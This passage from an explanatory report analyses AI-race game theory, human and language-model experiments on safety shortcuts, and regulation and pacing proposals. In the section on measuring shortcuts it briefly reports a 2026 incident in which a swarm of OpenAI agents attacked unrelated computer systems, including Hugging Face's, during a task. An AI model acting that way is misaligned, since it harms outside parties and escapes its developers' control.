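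59 + 5.4 > (1 − p_r) × (121.6 + 68),

or p_r > 0.66. If these were the only two strategies, the 10% group would be in the innovation zone, the 60% group in the dilemma zone and the 90% group in the compliance zone.

### Did more danger make people safer?

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions before collecting data. They predicted that people would be SAFE more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's taste for risk would affect how often they were UNSAFE. Registering predictions prevents researchers from presenting a pattern they found in the data as one they had predicted.

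Neither prediction held. The next table compares the volunteers' behaviour from the second round onwards with the predictions of the researchers' evolutionary model under strong selection, as *Humans Are More Diverse* reports them.

| Maximum setback risk | Two AS players earn (each) | Two AU players earn (each) | Predicted UNSAFE moves | Volunteers' UNSAFE moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
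| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The volunteers were much safer than predicted at 60% risk and much less safe than predicted at 90%. With more than 100 people in each of the two higher-risk groups, the experiment would almost certainly have shown the predicted drop in unsafe behaviour from 98% to 2% if it had occurred.

The researchers had measured the volunteers' willingness to take risks by asking them to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble they picked did not predict how often they played UNSAFE.

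The researchers added the 10% group later, after noticing that many people opened with an UNSAFE move and then reacted to their rival. Their revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. The 10% group did play UNSAFE significantly more often than either of the others, but the difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The groups had also played at different times, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the difference may come partly from who took part.

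These results count against using the model to forecast what inexperienced people will do in a single race. They are weaker evidence about the long run, because nobody played twice or saw how other pairs had done, so volunteers had no chance to become more careful after losing everything in a setback or seeing someone else do so.

### What went together with UNSAFE moves?

The study's best-known findings come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs to find which circumstances were associated with an UNSAFE move.

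The rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose UNSAFE, with a coefficient of about 0.6 in the fullest regression. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played SAFE, a 50% chance of choosing UNSAFE after a SAFE move by the rival would rise to about 65% after an UNSAFE move. People who opened with UNSAFE were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

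A player might follow a rival's UNSAFE move for at least three reasons: to retaliate (as CS does), to catch up, or to copy a choice that had just earned the rival 2.4 instead of 0.6. The experiment cannot separate these motives.

A second regression weakens the finding. It used the type of model that the researchers had registered for testing the effect of risk preference, and it gave each pair its own general level of UNSAFE play. Its best predictor was the player's own last move, with people who had just played UNSAFE less likely to play it again. The coefficient for the rival's move fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This method may hide part of the players' influence on each other, because two players who react to each other will develop a common level of UNSAFE play.

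The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests. After a round in which both players had been SAFE, being one step further behind was associated with more UNSAFE play, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 57%. This result was only just significant, and not significant when the researchers left out the player's opening move. But in the same regression, players who had been UNSAFE in the previous round were more likely to be UNSAFE again if they were ahead.

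Part of that reversal may occur because UNSAFE moves are faster, so people who often choose them tend to be in front. This could hide a real effect of falling behind. The rules gave trailing players a good reason to take shortcuts, since an UNSAFE move always paid more in the round and a player who still lost could not have a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal, because each move depends on the whole race so far, not only the last round. Every volunteer had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment cannot show how much safer people would have been with less competition, although the researchers recommend policies to reduce it.

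Most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. *Humans Are More Diverse* reanalysed the data with a machine-learning method. The rival's last move was again the most useful information, but the method identified SAFE and UNSAFE moves correctly only 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A model with a fourth strategy

Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy they call Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS) to the usual AS, AU and CS. CAS starts with UNSAFE and then copies the rival. They added it because many volunteers had played much like this.

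CAS needs only one UNSAFE move to beat AS. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, CAS has a 10% chance of a setback and earns about 99 on average, while two AS players earn 59 each. AS was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

The researchers calculated each strategy's payoff against each of the others, simulating 10,000 races for every pairing that involved CS or CAS. They then applied the Fermi rule to a population of 100. With a selection intensity of β = 2, AU was the most common strategy at maximum risks below 20%, CAS between 20% and 60%, and CS above 60%.

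Much of CS's success at high risk comes from the rule that only winners can have setbacks. At a maximum risk of 90%, CS earns 16.6 against AU over nine rounds, because it stays half a step behind and so is never at risk. Two AU players facing each other earn 6.8 each. If losers could also have setbacks, CS would earn only about 3.3 against AU.

Strong selection produces the sharp drop in the table above, but the volunteers did not show this drop. To bring the model closer to their behaviour, the researchers set the mutation rate at 5% and found that β = 0.01 then fitted best. At that intensity of selection, a player has a probability of only 0.52 of copying someone who earns 10 more. A 5% mutation rate is also too high to ignore mixed populations, as is usually done, so the researchers calculated the long-run shares over all possible mixtures.

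As in the experiment, the fitted model gives more UNSAFE play at 10% risk than at the two higher risks, and only a small difference between those two. This match is weaker support for the model than it may seem. Every strategy in the model has a mirror image with SAFE and UNSAFE exchanged (AS mirrors AU, and CS mirrors CAS), so if all four were equally common, exactly half of all moves would be UNSAFE, whatever the payoffs. Weak selection and frequent mutation push any population towards that half, and the volunteers were not far from it, with 56% to 64% of their moves UNSAFE. A model in which people chose mostly at random, with a slight preference for UNSAFE, would fit these three percentages about as well.

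How individuals played provides better evidence for CAS. *Humans Are More Diverse* sorted 341 of the volunteers into four rough types. Half were of a type that tended to open aggressively and follow the rival, and 39% were of a type that opened cautiously. The boundaries between the types were blurred, but a model without CAS clearly leaves out a common way of playing.

### Language models in the same race

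The August 2026 study *Humans Are More Diverse* gave the two-player game to seven large language models. Five were small or fast models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model raced against a copy of itself 30 times, ten at each of three risk levels. A program kept score and revealed the two moves only after both players had chosen.

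In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was UNSAFE 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People, at 56%, were in the middle. For five of the models, the researchers also published the share of UNSAFE moves over the whole race at each level of risk:

| Maximum setback risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
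|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became safer as the danger rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded to it. None of the five showed the sudden change between 60% and 90% that the evolutionary model predicts.

Claude Opus 5 did change suddenly, but at a lower risk. It chose UNSAFE in almost every round at 10% risk and in almost none at 90%, and its overall UNSAFE rate of 33% implies that it mostly chose SAFE at 60% too. Its usual choice at each level was the collectively better one, since the collective threshold is 0.13. Racing against a copy of itself may have made this easier, because the two players were likely to choose alike. The result might have been different against a less cooperative rival.

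The average rates don't show how narrow each model's range of play was. The researchers grouped the players' first five rounds by similarity and found eleven common patterns, all of which people used. GPT-5-nano used only three of them in 95% of its games, and nearly all of the two Claude models' games fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but half of its games fitted none of the eleven patterns. An experimenter who used one of these models in place of people would miss most of the variety in human play, even if the average was right.

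The best predictor of UNSAFE play also differed between the language models. It was the rival's last move for Claude Sonnet 5, as it was for people. It was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

A sentence in the instructions describing the company's executive as very cautious or very fond of risk could matter more than any of these. It changed the share of UNSAFE moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. People's own taste for risk had made almost no difference to how they played.

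The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. The baseline model predicts a wider dilemma zone as the number of teams grows, but neither language model became steadily less safe. GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE in 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races. Adding players also reduced the income per player and lengthened the instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of group size.

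It is uncertain whether the models could follow the game. The researchers tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. More capable models may well do better, but without the same test we cannot tell whether their moves reflect the incentives in the game or the wording of the instructions, so the researchers call the results exploratory.

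### Do people copy those who earn more?

The race experiment could not test the copying rule, because participants did not see how other pairs were doing. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) tested the rule with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Lenaerts is also one of the four creators of the baseline model.

The experiment placed 144 people in groups of 16, where each person had four neighbours. In each of 50 rounds, each player chose between two colours, one of which stood for cooperation, and the choice applied to all four neighbours. Eighty players could see their neighbours' choices and earnings, while the other 64 saw only the choices.

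Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% whether or not players could see their neighbours' earnings, so the averages show no sign of copying. But the two groups differed in which players changed their behaviour. In both groups, the fitted regression gives a player about a 29% chance of switching when their neighbours earned the same as they did. When a neighbour had earned 10 points more, the chance rose to about 44% for players who could see the earnings and 35% for those who could not.

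This broadly fits the Fermi rule, under which people are more likely to copy when the gap is larger. But the rule gives a 50% probability of copying when there is no gap, and these players mostly did not switch. Grujić and Lenaerts add that seeing a neighbour do better may have provoked an emotional reaction instead of a decision to imitate.

Earlier experiments were less favourable. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010) tested a stricter rule, under which everyone copies the most successful neighbour. In simulations, that rule led to either no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, but real players cooperated at an intermediate level.

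Other behaviour can also be mistaken for imitation. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012), about 75% of choices matched the last choice of the most successful neighbour. But that neighbour had nearly always defected, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying. The same problem would arise in a short innovation race, where the winner has usually played UNSAFE.

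Overall, the evidence suggests that people have a weak tendency to copy success when they can see it. However, students who change colour from one round to the next are in a very different situation from firms that change how they develop a product after watching a competitor for years. A firm may also see that its rival has won but not know which tests the rival skipped.

### The missing test of race length

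Neither the volunteers nor the language models played races of different expected lengths. Individual races varied in length by chance, but players could not respond to a length they did not know in advance. From the fifth round onwards, the expected number of remaining rounds was always the same.

Economists have varied the distance to the finish in experiments on patent races, in which players choose how much to invest but make no safety decision. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people each play ten races. In each round, players could invest nothing, a little or a lot, and the first to reach 16 points won the prize. They started near 0 points in the long races and near 8 in the short ones.

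On a scale from 0 to 2, average effort was 1.34 in the short races and 1.19 in the long ones, although the theory behind the experiment predicts that only the gap between the players matters. However, people who started with the long races tried about equally hard in both, while those who started with the short ones made less effort when the races became longer. The latter may have been learning or getting tired.

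An earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), tested the Harris and Vickers theory, in which leaders try harder than followers. Tied players invested more near the end, but this may have been part of a general tendency to invest more as the race went on. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Overall, Zizzo found only limited support for the theory.

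In Kassab and Xie's races, players who had fallen behind made the least effort and tied players made the most. This is consistent with the tendency that Fernández Domingos and Han report, because the two games had different costs. Investment in a patent race is wasted if the player loses, so a trailing player has reason to give up. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, an UNSAFE move brought more income immediately, and only winners faced its risk.

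These experiments suggest that people may compete harder when the finish is close. In the baseline model, behaviour is safer in long races because market income replaces the prize as the main incentive. The experiments don't test this explanation, because their players earned nothing during the race.

Such a test would not need thousands of rounds, because the model's predictions depend on the prize per round relative to the market income. Fernández Domingos and Han could keep their nine-round game and cut the prize from 100 points to 4, making each point worth more money so that people still cared about the result. That would make the prize worth 0.44 per round, a ninth of the market income. By their payoff rules, the risk above which CS is risk-dominant over AU would fall from 0.59 to 0.35. At a maximum risk of 50%, AU would therefore be risk-dominant with the large prize and CS with the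 small one.

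## Can a regulator tell which kind of race it is facing?

The modellers advise regulators to judge how long a race will last and how dangerous it is before making rules for it. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts call short races "AI sprints" and long ones "AI marathons" in *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (The Next Web, 2022). They would first regulate the races due to end soonest, because developers who skipped precautions always won the sprints in their simulations. They also warn that applying one rule to every race would sometimes do harm.

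The European Union sorts uses of AI by risk and applies stricter rules to the riskier ones. The modellers suggest that the EU should also consider the timeline. A law based only on risk would treat two technologies alike if both had a setback risk of 0.6. If the first is being developed in the worked example's short race, its developers will cut corners and earn less as a result, so a rule would help them. If the race for the second is long, CS prevails over AU without any rule.

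*To Regulate or Not* argues that it is enough for a regulator to know whether the prize is near or far, without an exact date. It recommends controlling speed when the prize is near and adjusting the level of monitoring when it is far. But in a short race, restraint helps developers only in the dilemma zone, so the regulator also needs to know the setback risk, which is much harder to find out.

### The Collingridge dilemma

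In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why new technologies are hard to regulate. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time it is in wide use and its effects are plain, too many people and firms depend on it for change to be quick or cheap.

*To Regulate or Not* uses the first half of this dilemma as a reason for building a model. But to follow the model's recommendations, a regulator would need much of the data that are missing early on. According to The Next Web, an EU white paper on AI acknowledges that governing bodies find it hard to know in advance which races will end in harmful technology.

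The dilemma is probably worst in short races, because the first good evidence about the risk may be the winner's finished product. In a long race, developers sell products for years before anyone wins, and some of the faults appear during that time.

A regulator can still make a reasonable decision without knowing the risk precisely. In the short race of the worked example, the payoff in an all-unsafe population falls linearly as the setback risk rises, so only the average of the regulator's estimates matters. If risks of 0.1 and 0.6 seem equally likely, the average is 0.35, just above the collective threshold of 0.34. Making everyone SAFE would then lower each developer's payoff by 18.3 per round in the first case and raise it by 20.2 in the second. The expected gain to developers is close to zero, so the decision would depend on the expected effects on the public.

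### How far away is the finish?

A regulator has to define what ends the race before it can estimate W. In AI, the end could be a system that can do AI research by itself, since the company that had it could improve all its other products faster than its rivals could improve theirs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, set the September 2026 and March 2028 target dates in October 2025. By its own measurements, the company met the first target on time.

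Company leaders' recent forecasts have been fairly accurate, even though they have an interest in sounding confident. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If the 18 months between September 2026 and OpenAI's target date stretch in the same proportion, its automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

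Almost everyone else underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

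Forecasts over a single year can be much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. A regulator could reasonably use such forecasts to track the technology from year to year, although a test score does not show when somebody will win the race.

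The regulator also has to predict how its own rule would affect the timeline, which is a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. They did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and experts think they still trail the top human forecasters on these.

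### Why a date does not settle the matter

Whether a race is short depends on how B/W compares with b. Multiplying both by W turns this into a comparison between the prize, B, and all the market income that developers will earn before the finish, bW. This version is easier for a regulator to use because both amounts are in dollars and there is no need to count rounds.

If OpenAI and Anthropic kept earning $100 billion a year for the 18 months from September 2026 to March 2028, they would take in $150 billion before the race ended. With the other values from the worked example, the crossing point between the two kinds of race is a prize of about 27% of that income, or $41 billion. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases, and all the figures after the first row are hypothetical.

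| Time to the finish | Income per year | Income before the finish | Prize at the crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $100 billion | $150 billion | $41 billion |
| 18 months | $500 billion | $750 billion | $206 billion |
| 10 years | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $274 billion |
| 10 years | $500 billion | $5 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

With a prize of $1 trillion, the first three races would be on the short side of the crossing point and the last on the long side. So a ten-year race can count as short, and a company earning $500 billion a year can still have more to gain from coming first than from its earnings during the race.

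The crossing point is not a sharp border, because it depends on the published payoff matrix, which exempts CS from the setback risk. If CS bears the risk of its own shortcuts, then at the same 27%, UNSAFE behaviour still spreads at risks up to 0.65, although SAFE is collectively better from 0.45 upward.

Nobody has measured the prize, but the companies' losses, despite their revenue, are a hint of its size. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on a conservative opinion site, puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion, and OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion. Investors who accept such losses must expect large earnings later. That fits a short race but does not prove it, because B includes only the earnings that depend on coming first, and the later earnings could come from ordinary sales in a growing market that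 several firms share. Still, with the finish possibly 18 months away, even a fairly modest prize would be enough to make the race short, so the race for automated AI research seems more likely to be short than long.

### Measuring the shortcuts

The speed advantage is probably the easiest of the remaining quantities to estimate. In a short race the collective threshold is 1 − 1/s, which is the share of a careful project's time spent on precautions. A regulator could estimate that share from project schedules.

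For example, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If a careful project takes 26 weeks and a careless rival would save only those six, s is 26/20, or 1.3, and the collective threshold is 0.23. If the careful project takes a year, the threshold is 0.12.

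The selection threshold hardly depends on these details. It stays above two thirds even if shortcuts save very little time, so a regulator who knows that a race is short can expect UNSAFE behaviour to spread at almost any plausible risk. The regulator needs s mainly to decide whether that spread is bad.

The setback risk, p_r, is the probability that the developer loses its own gains, which is different from the damage it does to others. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the economic damage minimal, but fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. Neither assessment is an estimate of p_r. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack and carried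 on with its business.

A regulator could not learn much from a clean record either. If a company had released ten models by taking shortcuts and none had ruined it, the risk per release could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is above the 23% threshold in the example with the 26-week project. The estimate also applies to the eleventh model only if that model is no more dangerous than the first ten, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

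The best hope for the detection probability is outside evaluators who work inside the companies. In September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give these evaluators the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have at banks. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and OpenAI followed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

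In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. thezvi also doubts that compulsory risk reports would expose a company that wanted to mislead, and points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for a Californian law and another of its own.

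According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI has called for a different kind of disclosure, a requirement that AI companies publish their progress towards AI that improves itself. This would help a regulator estimate W but reveal little about which companies are neglecting safety.

### Races that change length

W is fixed in the model, but AI is now speeding up AI research. Help Net Security reports that agents at OpenAI do 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human work. Research speeds up by less than a factor of four, because computing power and the tasks that agents cannot do limit it. If agents made half of a project four times as fast and didn't change the other half, the whole project would go 1.6 times as fast.

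Even that could move a race from one regime to the other. Developers who finish sooner earn less from the market during the race, which has the same effect in the model as reducing W. For example, CS prevails over AU in a race of 4,000 rounds with a setback risk of 0.6, but a 1.6-fold acceleration makes that race equivalent to one of 2,500 rounds, which is in the dilemma zone. A regulator who classified the race correctly at the start would then have the wrong rules by the end.

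Accidents can lengthen a race, but only if they delay every developer. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack left its rivals free to continue, so it was more like a loss of speed for one developer than a longer race.

*To Regulate or Not* warns that talk of how close AI is to human-level ability could strongly influence the race. A regulator who announces that a race is nearly over might persuade developers to drop their precautions.

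### Linked races and unequal rivals

A company may be in several races at once. OpenAI sells coding tools in what could be a long race, while it pursues an automated researcher in what looks like a short one. A regulator would therefore have to classify races rather than companies. The races are also connected. If winning one race guarantees winning a second with the same prize, B, the first is worth 2B, so a race that seems long by itself may be short once the later prize is counted.

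Unlike the model's equal rivals, a developer with a head start can be SAFE and still win if its lead is longer than the time its precautions take. According to the Townhall column, Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. With that lead, Anthropic and OpenAI could each spend six extra weeks on safety for two models in a row and stay ahead of Meta, even if Meta spent none, but neither has that large a lead over the other.

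A more basic objection is that there may be no single winner. Han and colleagues write in their 2026 review that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, whereas several advanced AI products may succeed at once. Free and commercial AI models could specialise in different fields, prices and uses. Laboratories might also share safety tests or look for faults in each other's systems, and Han and colleagues ask how such arrangements would change the laboratories' incentives to take risks.

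This objection bears more on the size of the dilemma than on whether it exists. Even if the runner-up gets a quarter of the prize, the dilemma zone still runs from 0.33 to 0.60. The present market, where two companies have very large revenues, is weak evidence about the future because it shows how developers share b. The review describes AI development as often "winner-takes-most", which seems the fairest description for now.

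### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Amodei took up the idea in September. His plan started with the evaluators, then moved to common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally to trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

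Amodei (2026) turned this into five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November. The table lists the principles, with the details Common Dreams reports, next to the model quantities they would affect.

| Proposal | Main effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally | Better estimates of p_r |
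| Independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models | B depends on passing the tests |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Higher p_fo |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build the next | Smaller s |
| Safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further | Smaller s and larger W |

In a short race, the power to block a release should matter most, because a developer that cannot release cannot collect the prize. Evaluators would achieve little unless their findings led to a delay or a refusal, since an UNSAFE developer in the game model can be caught in every round and still win.

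The effect of the waiting period depends on what developers can do during it. Suppose again that a project takes 26 weeks with precautions and 20 without. If everybody must then wait another 13 weeks, the UNSAFE developer still finishes six weeks ahead and wins the prize, and the selection threshold falls only from 0.74 to 0.72. But if developers can do the six weeks of safety work during the wait, both finish at the same time, and SAFE spreads at practically any risk.

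David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks the companies don't need any of this. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their two companies are the frontier. He wrote that demanding their preferred rules first would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry takes control of its own regulation. He later used the same term for the November plan.

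Sacks is right that the two leaders could slow down without falling behind everybody else. In the model's dilemma zone, whichever of them slowed down alone would lose to the other, which may be why neither has. They would have to agree to slow down together. Amodei argues that competition law makes some such agreements difficult without government support, but Sacks dismisses this argument as a pretext for a cartel.

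Sacks also argues that the companies have selfish reasons to be careful, because they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers avoid unpredictable products. In the model, this would mean that the setback risk is already high enough for SAFE to spread unaided. In a short race between two equal rivals, that risk would have to be above two thirds, and nothing that has happened to either company suggests it is that high.

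The charge of capture is stronger on costs. Every developer in the model pays the same c, but an audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion and half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. The Townhall column argues that large companies would welcome such rules for this reason. If audits drove out small firms, the remaining developers might become safer, since going from five teams to two lowers the selection threshold from 0.94 to 0.78 when s is 1.5. Customers could also pay higher prices, which the model leaves out.

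Other critics consider the plan too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. In the model, an effective ban would remove the prize and leave only the market income, turning a short race into a long one. The ban would have to bind every serious competitor, because a single UNSAFE team outside the rules could still win the prize.

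Amodei's milder plan has the same weakness, and the American and Chinese governments were hostile to it at first. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since moved closer to parts of the plan. Amodei credits it with an accord that recommends measures similar to the embedded evaluators, and with progress towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but neither limits the speed of development. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that the United States could slow down and keep its lead. Amodei wants to protect that lead with export controls on advanced chips, which would give American companies more time for precautions but also give China less reason to join an agreement.
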